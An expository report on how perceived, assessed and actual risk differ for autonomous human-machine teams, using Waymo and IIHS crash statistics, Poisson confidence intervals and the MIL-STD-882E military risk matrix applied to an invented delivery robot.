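# Perceived and actual risk, trust and safety in autonomous human-machine teams working in the field

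## Human-machine teams in open environments and the three senses of risk

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more autonomous systems that depend on each other's actions to succeed at a task. Such teams carry passengers through city traffic, fly surveillance missions, deliver meals along pavements and train for air combat. The people who build, regulate, operate and live beside them often disagree about how dangerous they are, as with driverless taxis. Waymo, which runs these taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Yet according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), more than nine in ten US adults have never taken such a ride, and 71%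 said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable taking one.

The two facts do not flatly contradict each other, since Waymo compiled the crash figures itself and discomfort differs from a belief about crash rates. Understanding how they fit together requires separating several ideas that people tend to merge in everyday talk of "safety".

### Autonomous systems and teams

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts for some period without a human directing each action. A lift also runs without a driver, but engineers call it automated because it repeats a fixed routine in a closed shaft. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes the two by self-determination. Under its definitions, an automated system depends on external control, while an autonomous one operates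 without human intervention and can adapt to unforeseen events during operation. Such a machine may still work closely with people. In the survey's comparison of concepts, human-autonomy teaming ranks high on both machine independence and human involvement.

The extent and kind of human involvement vary between systems. A robotaxi drives itself, but when its software cannot interpret a scene, such as a police officer waving traffic around a burst water main, it can send camera views to a remote helper, who answers a question or proposes a path. A drone holds its course and altitude while a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground choose where to fly it and where to point its cameras. A delivery robot travels along the pavement at walking pace and steers around pedestrians, and a remote supervisor takes over if it gets stuck at a kerb. An uncrewed wingman is a combat aircraft that flies itself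 alongside a crewed fighter, whose pilot assigns it tasks such as scouting ahead.

In each case the person and the machine can fail separately or fail to support each other. *Bidirectional Human-AI/Machine Collaborative and Autonomous Teams* (Lawless, 2024) cites the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, an Uber vehicle in 2018. The car's software was having difficulty categorising the pedestrian ahead, and the human operator may have been distracted. Though nominally a team, the car and the operator were acting independently of each other. Lawless holds that people and machines should depend on each other, so that a machine could also step in for a person who fails.

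### What an open environment adds

An open environment is a place that the designers do not control, where untrained people are present and unforeseen events occur. The owner of a factory robot can fence it off, train everyone who has access and cut the power when the gate opens. None of this is possible on a city street, which is full of bystanders, people who are exposed to the system but neither operate it nor chose to use it. They behave in ways that no training manual covers, such as jaywalking or stepping in front of a delivery robot to see whether it will stop. In a combat zone, some of the people nearby are also looking for ways to make the machine fail.

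Open environments limit what anyone can learn in advance. Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, a review in *Frontiers in Physics*, point out that even a faithful test environment never exactly matches the one where the machine will work. They also count social demands as part of an environment's complexity. By that measure, a robot that helps a patient at home arguably works in a more complex environment than a self-driving car, although the car is faster and far heavier.

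Two more terms, hazard and exposure, connect the environment to risk. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a wet road, a lost radio link or a ball rolling out between parked cars. Exposure is the amount of operation over which harm is counted, for instance miles, flight hours or deliveries. Suppose a fleet has 10 injury crashes in 5 million miles one year and 20 in 20 million miles the next. The number of crashes has doubled, but the rate has halved from 2 to 1 per million miles. The operator will probably quote the rate. A resident whose street the cars now use all day has more crashes nearby than before, and would be right to think so. For that resident, encounters with the machine may be a more natural unit of exposure than miles, since a pedestrian's risk comes from those encounters.

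### Words borrowed from human teams

Much of the vocabulary for human-machine teams was first used to describe groups of people. Greenberg and Marble argue that these words lose part of their meaning when engineers apply them to machines, and that members of one project can use the same word for different things without noticing. They pair four such words with narrower ones: autonomy with automation, trust with reliability, ethics with governance, and teammate with tool.

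Greenberg and Marble describe automation as performing a pre-specified task in a controlled setting. Autonomy among people means freedom from another's authority in one's own decisions, which nobody wants from a machine. Machine autonomy, as engineers use the term, is closer to a permission. People let a machine act unsupervised once tests and experience have shown what it can do, or because they cannot control it where it works. Autonomy in this sense describes a relationship, so it can change while the machine stays the same. A regulator who suspends a robotaxi permit, for example, removes the car's autonomy without changing its software. Greenberg and Marble add that lethal autonomous weapons remain in many respects more automated than autonomous, because they fire when preset conditions hold and cannot weigh anything outside their programming.

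Reliability is the consistency with which a machine performs. Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what another may unpredictably do. Between people, it depends on the other's ability, benevolence and integrity. A machine has only ability, which in practice means predictable performance; anything resembling benevolence or integrity has to come from the people who designed it. Greenberg and Marble therefore criticise experiments in which participants report more "trust" in a robot they control themselves, since control removes the vulnerability that trust requires. They suggest comparing the reliability a person perceives with the reliability the machine has demonstrated, and not using the word "trust" for either.

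They also claim that a machine which works 999 times in 1,000 may be bad for trust. Research on learning shows that a response built on unbroken reward disappears quickly once the reward stops, and they expect trust to disappear in the same way after one failure if users haven't been told when or why the system fails. This is an analogy from conditioning to autonomous machines, and they report no test of it.

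Ethics involves both governance and the machine's own capacities. Governance sets rules for the people who design and use a system, and official policy documents on AI ethics deal only with these rules. They don't address whether the machine itself can recognise that an action would hurt someone. Greenberg and Marble give the example of a chess-playing robot at the Moscow Open that broke a child's finger. Its makers had given it the ability to act but left the judgement to people.

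There is some experimental evidence for the last pair. Walliser and colleagues, whose study the review describes, had participants work with either a human or an autonomous partner, and told them either to collaborate with it as a teammate or to direct it as a tool. Participants in the teammate condition sent more messages about the task, and they sent as many to the machine as to the human. But they sent acknowledgements and comments on performance only to humans. Greenberg and Marble take the study as support for treating teamwork with machines as social. It also supports the slightly weaker claim that people will coordinate with a machine while withholding some of the courtesies they extend to a colleague. Researchers who study human teams often require members to share a common identity, while many engineers call any group of people and robots a "team". The definition used here falls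 between the two, requiring interdependence but not a common identity.

### Actual, assessed and perceived risk

"Risk" can refer to three quantities. One is actual risk, the true frequency and severity of harm per unit of exposure. Nobody observes it directly. A fleet that goes a year without killing anyone may be very safe or just lucky, and that year's record alone may not be enough to tell which.

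An engineering assessment estimates actual risk from analysis, tests or operating records, and it always involves choices. Waymo, for example, raises the human injury-crash rate in its comparison because roughly 32% of such crashes are never reported to the police, and it acknowledges that this national estimate may not fit the cities where its cars run. The choice of outcome also changes the result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt, and found Waymo's rate 68% below that of human drivers. Both results favour Waymo's cars, but they estimate different things, and either could be somewhat off.

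Perceived risk is a person's own judgement of how dangerous something is. Questions about comfort measure it only indirectly, since someone may dislike the idea of an empty driver's seat and still think the car safe. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked about it more directly, by having US adults choose whether a car with an average driver or a driverless car is currently safer to encounter at a crosswalk. The car with an average driver was chosen by 61% and the driverless car by 11%, so the majority view is the opposite of what the available assessments indicate.

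A simple identity relates the three quantities:

(perceived − actual) = (perceived − assessed) + (assessed − actual)

The assessed value cancels on the right, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are. It is useful because it separates two kinds of error. The left side is public error, the difference between what people believe and the truth. The last term is expert error, the difference between the engineers' estimate and the truth. The remaining term, perceived minus assessed, is the disagreement between the public and the engineers. Of the three, only this disagreement can be measured from a survey and a safety report.

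Take an invented delivery robot. The public believes that it injures 10 people per million deliveries, the manufacturer's engineers estimate 2, and the truth is 4:

(10 − 4) = (10 − 2) + (2 − 4), or 6 = 8 − 2

The public overestimates the danger by 6. It differs from the engineers by 8, because the engineers are too low by 2. Now suppose that the truth is 10:

(10 − 10) = (10 − 2) + (2 − 10), or 0 = 8 − 8

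In this case, the survey and the engineers' estimate are unchanged, but the public is right and expert error accounts for the whole disagreement. Anyone who treats a gap between public opinion and expert assessment as proof of public ignorance assumes that expert error is zero. That may be a fair approximation for common kinds of crash in a fleet with hundreds of millions of recorded miles, but it would be a guess for an uncrewed wingman that has never flown in a war.

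The calculation also needs all three values in the same unit, which surveys rarely provide. Respondents who answer that a human driver is "safer" don't say by how much, and an average over thousands of respondents can hide one group that overestimates the danger and another that underestimates it.

### When people judge different harms

A third source of disagreement falls outside the formula, which assumes that everyone is estimating the same quantity. In practice, the engineer and the resident may be adding up different harms. Suppose both agree that, per million deliveries, the delivery robot causes 2 injuries and blocks the path of somebody in a wheelchair 500 times. An engineer who counts only injuries gets a total of 2. A resident who counts each blockage as a hundredth of an injury gets 2 + 500 × 0.01 = 7. Neither has made a factual mistake, and more testing will not resolve their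 disagreement about which harms to include and how much weight to give each.

People also object to autonomous vehicles for reasons that crash rates don't measure. HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) describes research from the University of California San Diego in which most respondents worried that the technology could eliminate jobs and many expected it to worsen income inequality. The survey dates from late 2021, when far fewer people had seen a robotaxi, but the worry has persisted. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of people in Britain were uneasy about driverless cars, and Jervis's *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (2026) reported that job losses are the leading fear there.

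Greenberg and Marble use the word "vulnerability" for being open to physical, psychological or financial harm. They argue that engineers tend to replace it with risk or uncertainty because those can be expressed as probabilities. In their view, a person who works beside a machine and worries about what it will do next is already worse off, even if the machine never touches anyone. The machine has nothing comparable at stake. Injury rates leave out the person's worry, though one can doubt that it should weigh much against broken bones.

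One dispute, or one person's view, can involve public error, expert error and concern about different harms. Someone who resents robotaxis for taking drivers' work may also tell a pollster that they are dangerous, so an answer about safety can partly reflect an objection about employment. One way to separate the two is to ask whether people would still object if they accepted the injury figures. A resident who drops the objection after seeing a sound injury record was mistaken about how often harm occurs, while one who accepts the record and still wants the robots off the pavement is making a claim about which harms should count.

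## Actual risk estimated from operating records

The most direct evidence of how much harm a machine does is its operating record. Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles for analysts to compare their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. The result depends on which crashes the analysts count and what they assume about human drivers.

### How a harm rate is built

A harm rate is the number of events divided by exposure, so the analyst must first decide what counts as an event. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report that Waymo filed with federal regulators about a collision in Atlanta in October 2026. A speeding car hit an SUV at a junction, kept going and ran into a Waymo that had stopped to let it pass. Two people in the speeding car alleged serious injuries. Under Waymo's method this is a Waymo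 injury crash, because the company counts any crash in traffic that involves contact with its car, whoever caused it. Police databases also count human drivers' crashes regardless of fault, so a driver rear-ended at a red light adds to the human rate.

The benchmark is the human rate for the same kind of event. Multiplying that rate by the machine's miles gives the expected number of crashes for average drivers over the same distance.

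The confidence interval accounts for chance, since a fleet whose true crash rate never changes will still have good and bad years. Statisticians usually model crash counts with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when the long-run average is known. From an observed count, they work backwards to the range of averages that could plausibly have produced it. For 100 crashes, the 95% interval runs from about 81 to 122. For 4 crashes, it runs from about 1 to 10, which is too wide to be much use.

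Human drivers cover vastly more miles than any robotaxi fleet, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty in comparing their crash rates comes from the fleet's small number of crashes. Waymo had 34 airbag crashes in 71 million miles, and the uncertainty interval hardly changes whether the human benchmark comes from 100 million miles or from trillions.

### Why human and machine crash counts do not match

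Companies that run automated vehicles report many more trivial incidents than human drivers do. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required them to report crashes under a Standing General Order. Until June 2025 the order covered almost any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers generally have to report a crash only if it causes an injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing the raw reports with police records therefore makes automated vehicles look more dangerous than they are.

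Human drivers also fail to report many crashes that they should. NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo uses the second figure to correct its human benchmark. If police records hold only 68% of injury crashes, the true number is 1.47 times the recorded one (1 ÷ 0.68). Without this correction, the benchmark across Waymo's cities would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82%.

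Crash rates also vary by road, so the human benchmark should reflect where a fleet drives. In an invented city, drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. If people do a fifth of their driving in the centre, the city average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a weighted benchmark of 4.8. If the fleet's actual rate is 3, it looks slightly worse than human drivers against the city average but much better against the weighted benchmark. Waymo (2025) added this kind of weighting to its published comparison in March of that year. The comparison still can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

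### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, dealt with these problems differently. They began with 1,692 federal incident records covering July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because companies filed updates on the same crash, and General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise each reported every Cruise incident. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents.

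They then dropped 239 incidents that happened off public roads, involved a human driving the car, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two with no usable narrative, which left 736.

Next, the three researchers read the narratives and applied their reasonable-person test for police reporting, imagining each car without expensive sensors or a well-known company's name on it. They could not simply use repair costs, because a light knock can destroy an expensive sensor. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but generally not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. If two of the three agreed on a case, that decided it, and they discussed the rest. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577.

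This coding is subjective, but it can be checked against the federal records, which sometimes mention police involvement. They mention it for 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases, so the coding matches police involvement fairly well. It probably also counts some crashes that no ordinary driver would have reported, which makes the machines look worse.

The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. Its cars had 64 "yes" or "maybe" crashes in 49.96 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million. Both rates exclude motorways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

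In the same data, the comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the reporting threshold. Waymo's rate is 88% below the human rate if only the 25 "yes" crashes count, and about 83% above it if all 372 driverless incidents in the final sample count, including scrapes. The second comparison is plainly unfair, but anyone who divides the raw federal reports by mileage is making a similar one.

By city, Teoh and colleagues found the following rates of police-reportable crashes per million miles:

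| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.56 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The pooled human rate reflects where humans drive, which differs from where Waymo drives. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's miles there gives 192 expected crashes. The 64 observed are 67% fewer, so the mix of cities hardly affects the total.

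Austin is the only city where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, but its 2 crashes there are too few to show a real difference. At the human rate, 1.9 crashes would be expected over the same 555,000 miles. One crash fewer would have put Waymo 48% below human drivers, and one more 55% above. The 95% interval for 2 events is 0.24 to 7.2, or 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. A clearer estimate comes from the 21 million miles Waymo's cars had driven in Austin by June 2026, when their injury-crash rate was 84% below the benchmark by the company's count.

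Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Results for some other types of crash are uncertain. The estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but it was based on only three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

### Why the two estimates differ in San Francisco

The gap between IIHS's 68% and Waymo's 82% nearly disappears when both estimates cover the same outcome. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction.

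That agreement is partly coincidence, as the San Francisco figures show. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's injury-crash rate there at 0.31 per million miles, against 1.27 for human drivers, a reduction of 76%. Waymo's own figures through June 2026 are 0.67 and 6.71, a reduction of 90%. Waymo's figure for its own vehicles is about double the IIHS figure, and its human benchmark is more than five times as high.

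The two estimates of Waymo's own rate differ at least partly because Waymo counts any alleged injury, while the IIHS researchers left out crashes that they thought nobody would have reported. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap between the benchmarks, but removing it lowers Waymo's benchmark only from 6.71 to about 4.6, still more than three times the IIHS figure. Geography probably explains much of the rest. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo uses county records and weights them towards the dense streets where its cars drive most. The mileage data may also contribute, since Teoh and colleagues noticed that recorded human mileage around San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error.

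Waymo's benchmark has also changed over time. San Francisco's human injury rate was 7.91 in an earlier version of the page and has since fallen to 6.71. The fall may reflect the service's expansion into quieter parts of the Bay Area, which would change the weighting.

Waymo's injury crash rate is 47% lower than the lower IIHS benchmark even when Waymo's higher count is used (0.67 against 1.27). This comparison is biased against Waymo because it includes every alleged injury in Waymo's crashes but only police-reported injuries in the benchmark. The evidence for fewer injury crashes in San Francisco is therefore strong, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

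### What three serious-injury crashes can show

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its benchmark predicts, or 55 fewer. Its summary doesn't state the number that did occur, but the two figures are enough to recover it. Let E be the expected number and O the observed one. The unrounded reduction is 94.82%, so:

E − O = 55 and O = 0.0518 × E

0.9482 × E = 55, so E ≈ 58 and O ≈ 3

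The city percentages imply that one of the three crashes happened in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

The 95% interval around 3 runs from 0.62 to 8.77. A fleet would have three or fewer such crashes only 2.5% of the time if the true average were 8.77, and three or more only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.62. Dividing these limits by the expected 58 gives 1% and 15%, so the plausible reduction is 85% to 99%. Chance is a very poor explanation for a difference this large, and a faulty benchmark could explain it only if it were more than six times too high (58 ÷ 8.77 = 6.6).

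However, the interval accounts only for chance. Waymo relies on police reports to confirm serious injuries and marks a case as unknown until it obtains one, so a recent crash may be added to the count late. Newer crashes, such as the Atlanta collision, could also change the total. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) describes another, on 16 November, which involved two Waymos and left one person with life-threatening injuries. Because Waymo counts vehicles instead of crashes, the Phoenix crash could add two to the total if both cars were hit. Together, the two crashes could raise the total from three to six within a few months, although the expected number will also have risen with the mileage.

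A safety figure for a single city can rest on too few miles to be strong evidence. In the Atlanta area, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, meaning it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would have had none about 15% of the time.

### Deaths

Deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles of driving provide little information about how often they occur. At least three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* lists the first death in a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes the second, that September, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo turning into a car park and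 was thrown into the path of another car. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported the third, in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo's published figures don't include the Dallas death because they stop in June and don't cover that city.

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles Waymo had driven at the time by its first two fatal crashes. The result, one fatal crash per 64 million miles, is worse than the US average of about one death per 80 million miles.

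That comparison mixes deaths with involvements in fatal crashes. When two cars collide and one person dies, national statistics record one death against the miles driven by both cars, but both cars were involved in a fatal crash. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or once per 45 million miles. At that rate, 127 million miles would produce 2.8 involvements, so Waymo's two were unremarkable.

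By June 2026 the expected number of fatal crashes had grown to 6, and the known number was still two. Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths, so its total of three allows at most one more confirmed fatal crash. If the true rate matched that of human drivers, two or fewer would occur about 6% of the time. This suggests a lower rate than that of human drivers, but the 95% interval for two events extends to 7.2 and so includes 6. Raifman's simple division now gives 136 million miles per fatal crash, better than the national average. That comparison reversed in nine months without a new fatal crash, so it is not yet very informative.

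A fleet would have to drive 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below one per 80 million miles. This figure comes from the rule of three, which statisticians use when no deaths have occurred. If the expected number of deaths is λ, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. After N miles without a death, the rate is therefore below 3 ÷ N with 95% confidence, and a limit of one per 80 million miles requires 3 × 80 million miles.

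Once deaths occur, the distance needed to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers grows quickly. A fleet that halves the death rate needs about 1.3 billion miles to show it, enough for 8 deaths where human drivers would have had 16. A 20% improvement takes nearly 8 billion miles to detect, and a 5% improvement takes more than 100 billion. These calculations explain the wide range in a 2016 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The study, which Zipper quotes, concluded that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. At the time, RAND was arguing that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went into service. Waymo has since passed the lower end of the range, but its record includes deaths.

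Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that clear comparisons will require around 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it lacks the mileage for conclusions about deaths alone. The large fall in serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but the evidence is indirect because fatal crashes may differ from those that cause injuries.

### Objections to the robotaxi record

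The most general objection is that the developers hold the data. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told Zipper that he had seen promising numbers from developers but no unbiased, transparent analysis. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location datasets. The IIHS study, which appeared six months later, partly addresses Liu's complaint because outsiders chose the method. However, they relied on Waymo for the mileage and the crash narratives, and nearly all the narratives contained redactions. Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold to erase the IIHS result.

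Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's publicly available reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, someone ran into it from another direction. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and in four the fault was mixed or unclear. Waymo wrote these reports, so they may understate its cars' fault, though there is little room for interpretation when a car is hit from behind at a red light.

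One of the two crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo shows a gap in the method. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for motorways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV swerved round it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison leaves out such crashes because police data don't list untouched vehicles. This treats Waymos and human drivers alike, but a car that stops in odd places may cause such crashes more often than a human driver would, and the comparison would miss the difference.

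Liu also complains that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on city streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less, within areas the company chose. Removing motorways from the human benchmark makes the comparison fairer, but it cannot show how the cars would perform on motorways or in heavy snow, where Waymo has little or no record.

Koopman notes that about half of Waymo's mileage in California has no passenger, and a robotaxi never has a driver to injure. An ordinary taxi carries only the driver half the time and a passenger too the other half, so it averages 1.5 occupants to the robotaxi's 0.5. Koopman would therefore expect a third as much harm to robotaxi occupants even if the two crashed equally often. Teoh and colleagues agree that empty seats lower the injury rate, since 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. But empty seats can't explain the whole difference. Airbags still deploy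 in an empty Waymo, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% below the benchmark. The IIHS count also includes crashes without injuries.

Liu doubts that a record combining several software versions describes the current one, and Koopman suggests that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo says it tests each major update before release, but that testing belongs to its safety case, the structured argument that the car is safe enough to use. The published record partly addresses the concern. At the end of 2025, after about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than expected of human drivers, which works out to 3 instead of 38. The count was still 3 in June 2026, so the most recent 100 million miles added none, where human drivers would have had about 20. Late police reports could change that count, and six months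 of past driving can't show how safe the next update will be.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that the statistics leave out what remote helpers contribute. Waymo answered that an outside auditor had found its remote assistance in line with good industry practice, but an audit of procedures doesn't measure how often helpers prevent a crash or contribute to one. The crash rate measures the combined performance of the car and remote staff, so it could change if each helper had to look after more cars.

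A lower crash rate per mile does not guarantee fewer crashes overall. Koopman prefers to count deaths per head of population, because cheap and pleasant robotaxis may lead people to travel more. With an injury-crash rate 82% below that of human drivers, robotaxis could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. A robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey, or that nobody would otherwise have made, adds some risk from the first mile.

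### Fleets that publish no mileage

No comparable estimate exists for other robotaxi companies. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, and US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless Cruise cars before the company stopped driverless operation in 2023, but they could not calculate a crash rate because they had no mileage data.

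The same difficulty affects the companies still operating. Understanding AI found five injury crashes involving Zoox vehicles between August 2025 and March 2026, some with a safety driver aboard. Without the mileage, the crash rate can't be calculated. It would be 0.5 per million miles if the vehicles had driven 10 million miles, but 5 per million if they had driven 1 million. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, but it redacted almost everything important from its reports, including what happened. In China, Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but its crash rate can't be calculated either because the government publishes no crash data.

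IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for a better federal reporting system. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation. They also warn that people cannot keep reading every narrative by hand as fleets grow.

### Drones, delivery robots, mining trucks and humanoids

Machines other than road vehicles usually lack even a shared unit of exposure. Military aviation comes closest to having one, since the US Air Force has long reported its serious accidents, including those of its large drones, per 100,000 flight hours. This rate measures how often aircraft crash but not the danger to people below, because an hour over a desert counts the same as an hour over a suburb, where a falling drone is much more likely to hit someone. For small civilian drones, total flight hours are often unknown.

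The risk from delivery robots could be estimated per completed delivery, but only if someone also recorded every collision, fall and blocked path. Pedestrians who stumble over a robot may never report it, so the records would probably undercount minor harm. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, report even light contact.

Driverless mining trucks work on sites where the operator controls access, so their record provides little evidence about risk in open environments. Taking the driver out of the cab removes the person most exposed to a rollover, so injuries can fall even if the trucks hit things as often as before. Separating this effect from a change in the collision rate requires data on collisions per operating hour as well as injuries.

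Humanoid robots have the shortest records, and even a record without injuries can be misleading. Suppose a company's humanoids work 100,000 hours near people without hurting anyone. By the rule of three, their true injury rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000 hours, or one per 33,000. At that rate, someone who worked beside such a robot full time, roughly 2,000 hours a year, could expect the robot to injure them about every 17 years. If the company had kept people behind a barrier for most of those 100,000 hours, fewer hours would count as exposure and the possible rate would be higher.

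## Engineering assessment of risk before deployment

Delivery robots and humanoids have records too short to show how often they hurt people, and a machine that has not yet entered service has no record, so engineers have to judge the risk by analysis. They list what could go wrong, estimate how severe and how likely each outcome is, change the design and estimate again. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, and someone must decide whether to accept it.

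### The military risk matrix

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) sets out how military programmes should identify and track hazards. Analysts first look for hazards in the system's hardware, software and operating environment, and at the points where people interact with it. They also study accidents involving similar systems. They record each hazard in a tracking system, which the programme maintains for as long as the system is in service.

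Every hazard then gets a severity category and a probability level. A Catastrophic outcome is a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital. A Marginal injury costs someone at least one day's work, and a Negligible one doesn't. (The standard has parallel criteria for environmental damage and smaller financial losses.) The two ratings together give a risk level. The probabilities below are example values from the standard's appendix, for a single item over its lifetime:

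| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in 1,000,000) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

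A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment are never enough to place a hazard at this level. Measured frequencies are preferable under the standard, but where none exist, analysts may rely on verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible" for Remote.

MIL-STD-882E, first amended in September 2023, is still the edition in force. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E*, a Defense Department briefing, that the amendments dealt with harm to civilians. A working group had since found 62 gaps in the standard, and the Air Force was to draft a successor, 882F, if the department chose to revise it. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local safety rules from May 2026, still refers to 882E.

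### A delivery robot worked through the matrix

No civilian company has to use the military matrix, but a delivery robot shows how it works. Suppose the robot leaves a shop and crosses the pavement to a waiting van. The hazard is that it moves into the path of a pedestrian it has not detected. In this invented case, each robot makes 10,000 crossings in its lifetime, and in one crossing in 10 a pedestrian is on a collision course. The robot misses one such pedestrian in 10,000, and one pedestrian in 10 fails to step aside in time:

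10,000 × 1/10 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 0.01 collisions per robot lifetime

Suppose also that one collision in 5 injures someone badly enough to miss a day's work, and that one in 1,000 is fatal, because a frail person can die after a fall. The lifetime probability is then 1 in 500 for an injury and 1 in 100,000 for a death. The injury is a Medium risk (Marginal and Occasional), while the death is a Serious risk (Catastrophic and Remote). An engineer who rated only the typical collision would miss the Serious risk.

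In its safety standard, the Department of Defense ranks mitigations by how well they work. The best is to eliminate the hazard, for instance by having a shop assistant carry parcels to the van instead of a robot. The next best is to change the design, for instance by making the robot lighter and slower, and then to add a safety device, such as a bumper that cuts the motors on contact. Warning lights and chimes rank lower, and signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. The department advises against relying on this last group alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards. These measures are even weaker on a public street, because the company can train its staff but not passersby.

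If a lower speed and a bumper made both injuries and deaths ten times rarer, the probability of a death would fall to exactly one in a million, at the bottom edge of Remote, and the risk would stay Serious. The injury would move from Occasional to Remote and stay Medium, so the tenfold improvement would change neither rating. A twentyfold improvement would move the death into the Improbable row and lower its rating to Medium. The rating could never reach Low, because a hazard that can kill is rated at least Medium until the designers eliminate it.

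These ratings are for a single robot. After the twentyfold improvement, a fleet of 100,000 would still injure about 10 people over its lifetime, though it would probably kill nobody. The standard has separate verbal descriptions for fleets, so analysts need to state which set they are using.

The standard requires an authorised official to accept the residual risk before anyone is exposed to the hazard. If that risk is Serious or High, a representative of the system's users must also agree. Analysts must consider harm to the public, but the standard does not require the public's agreement.

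### Faults, shortcomings and unsafe interactions

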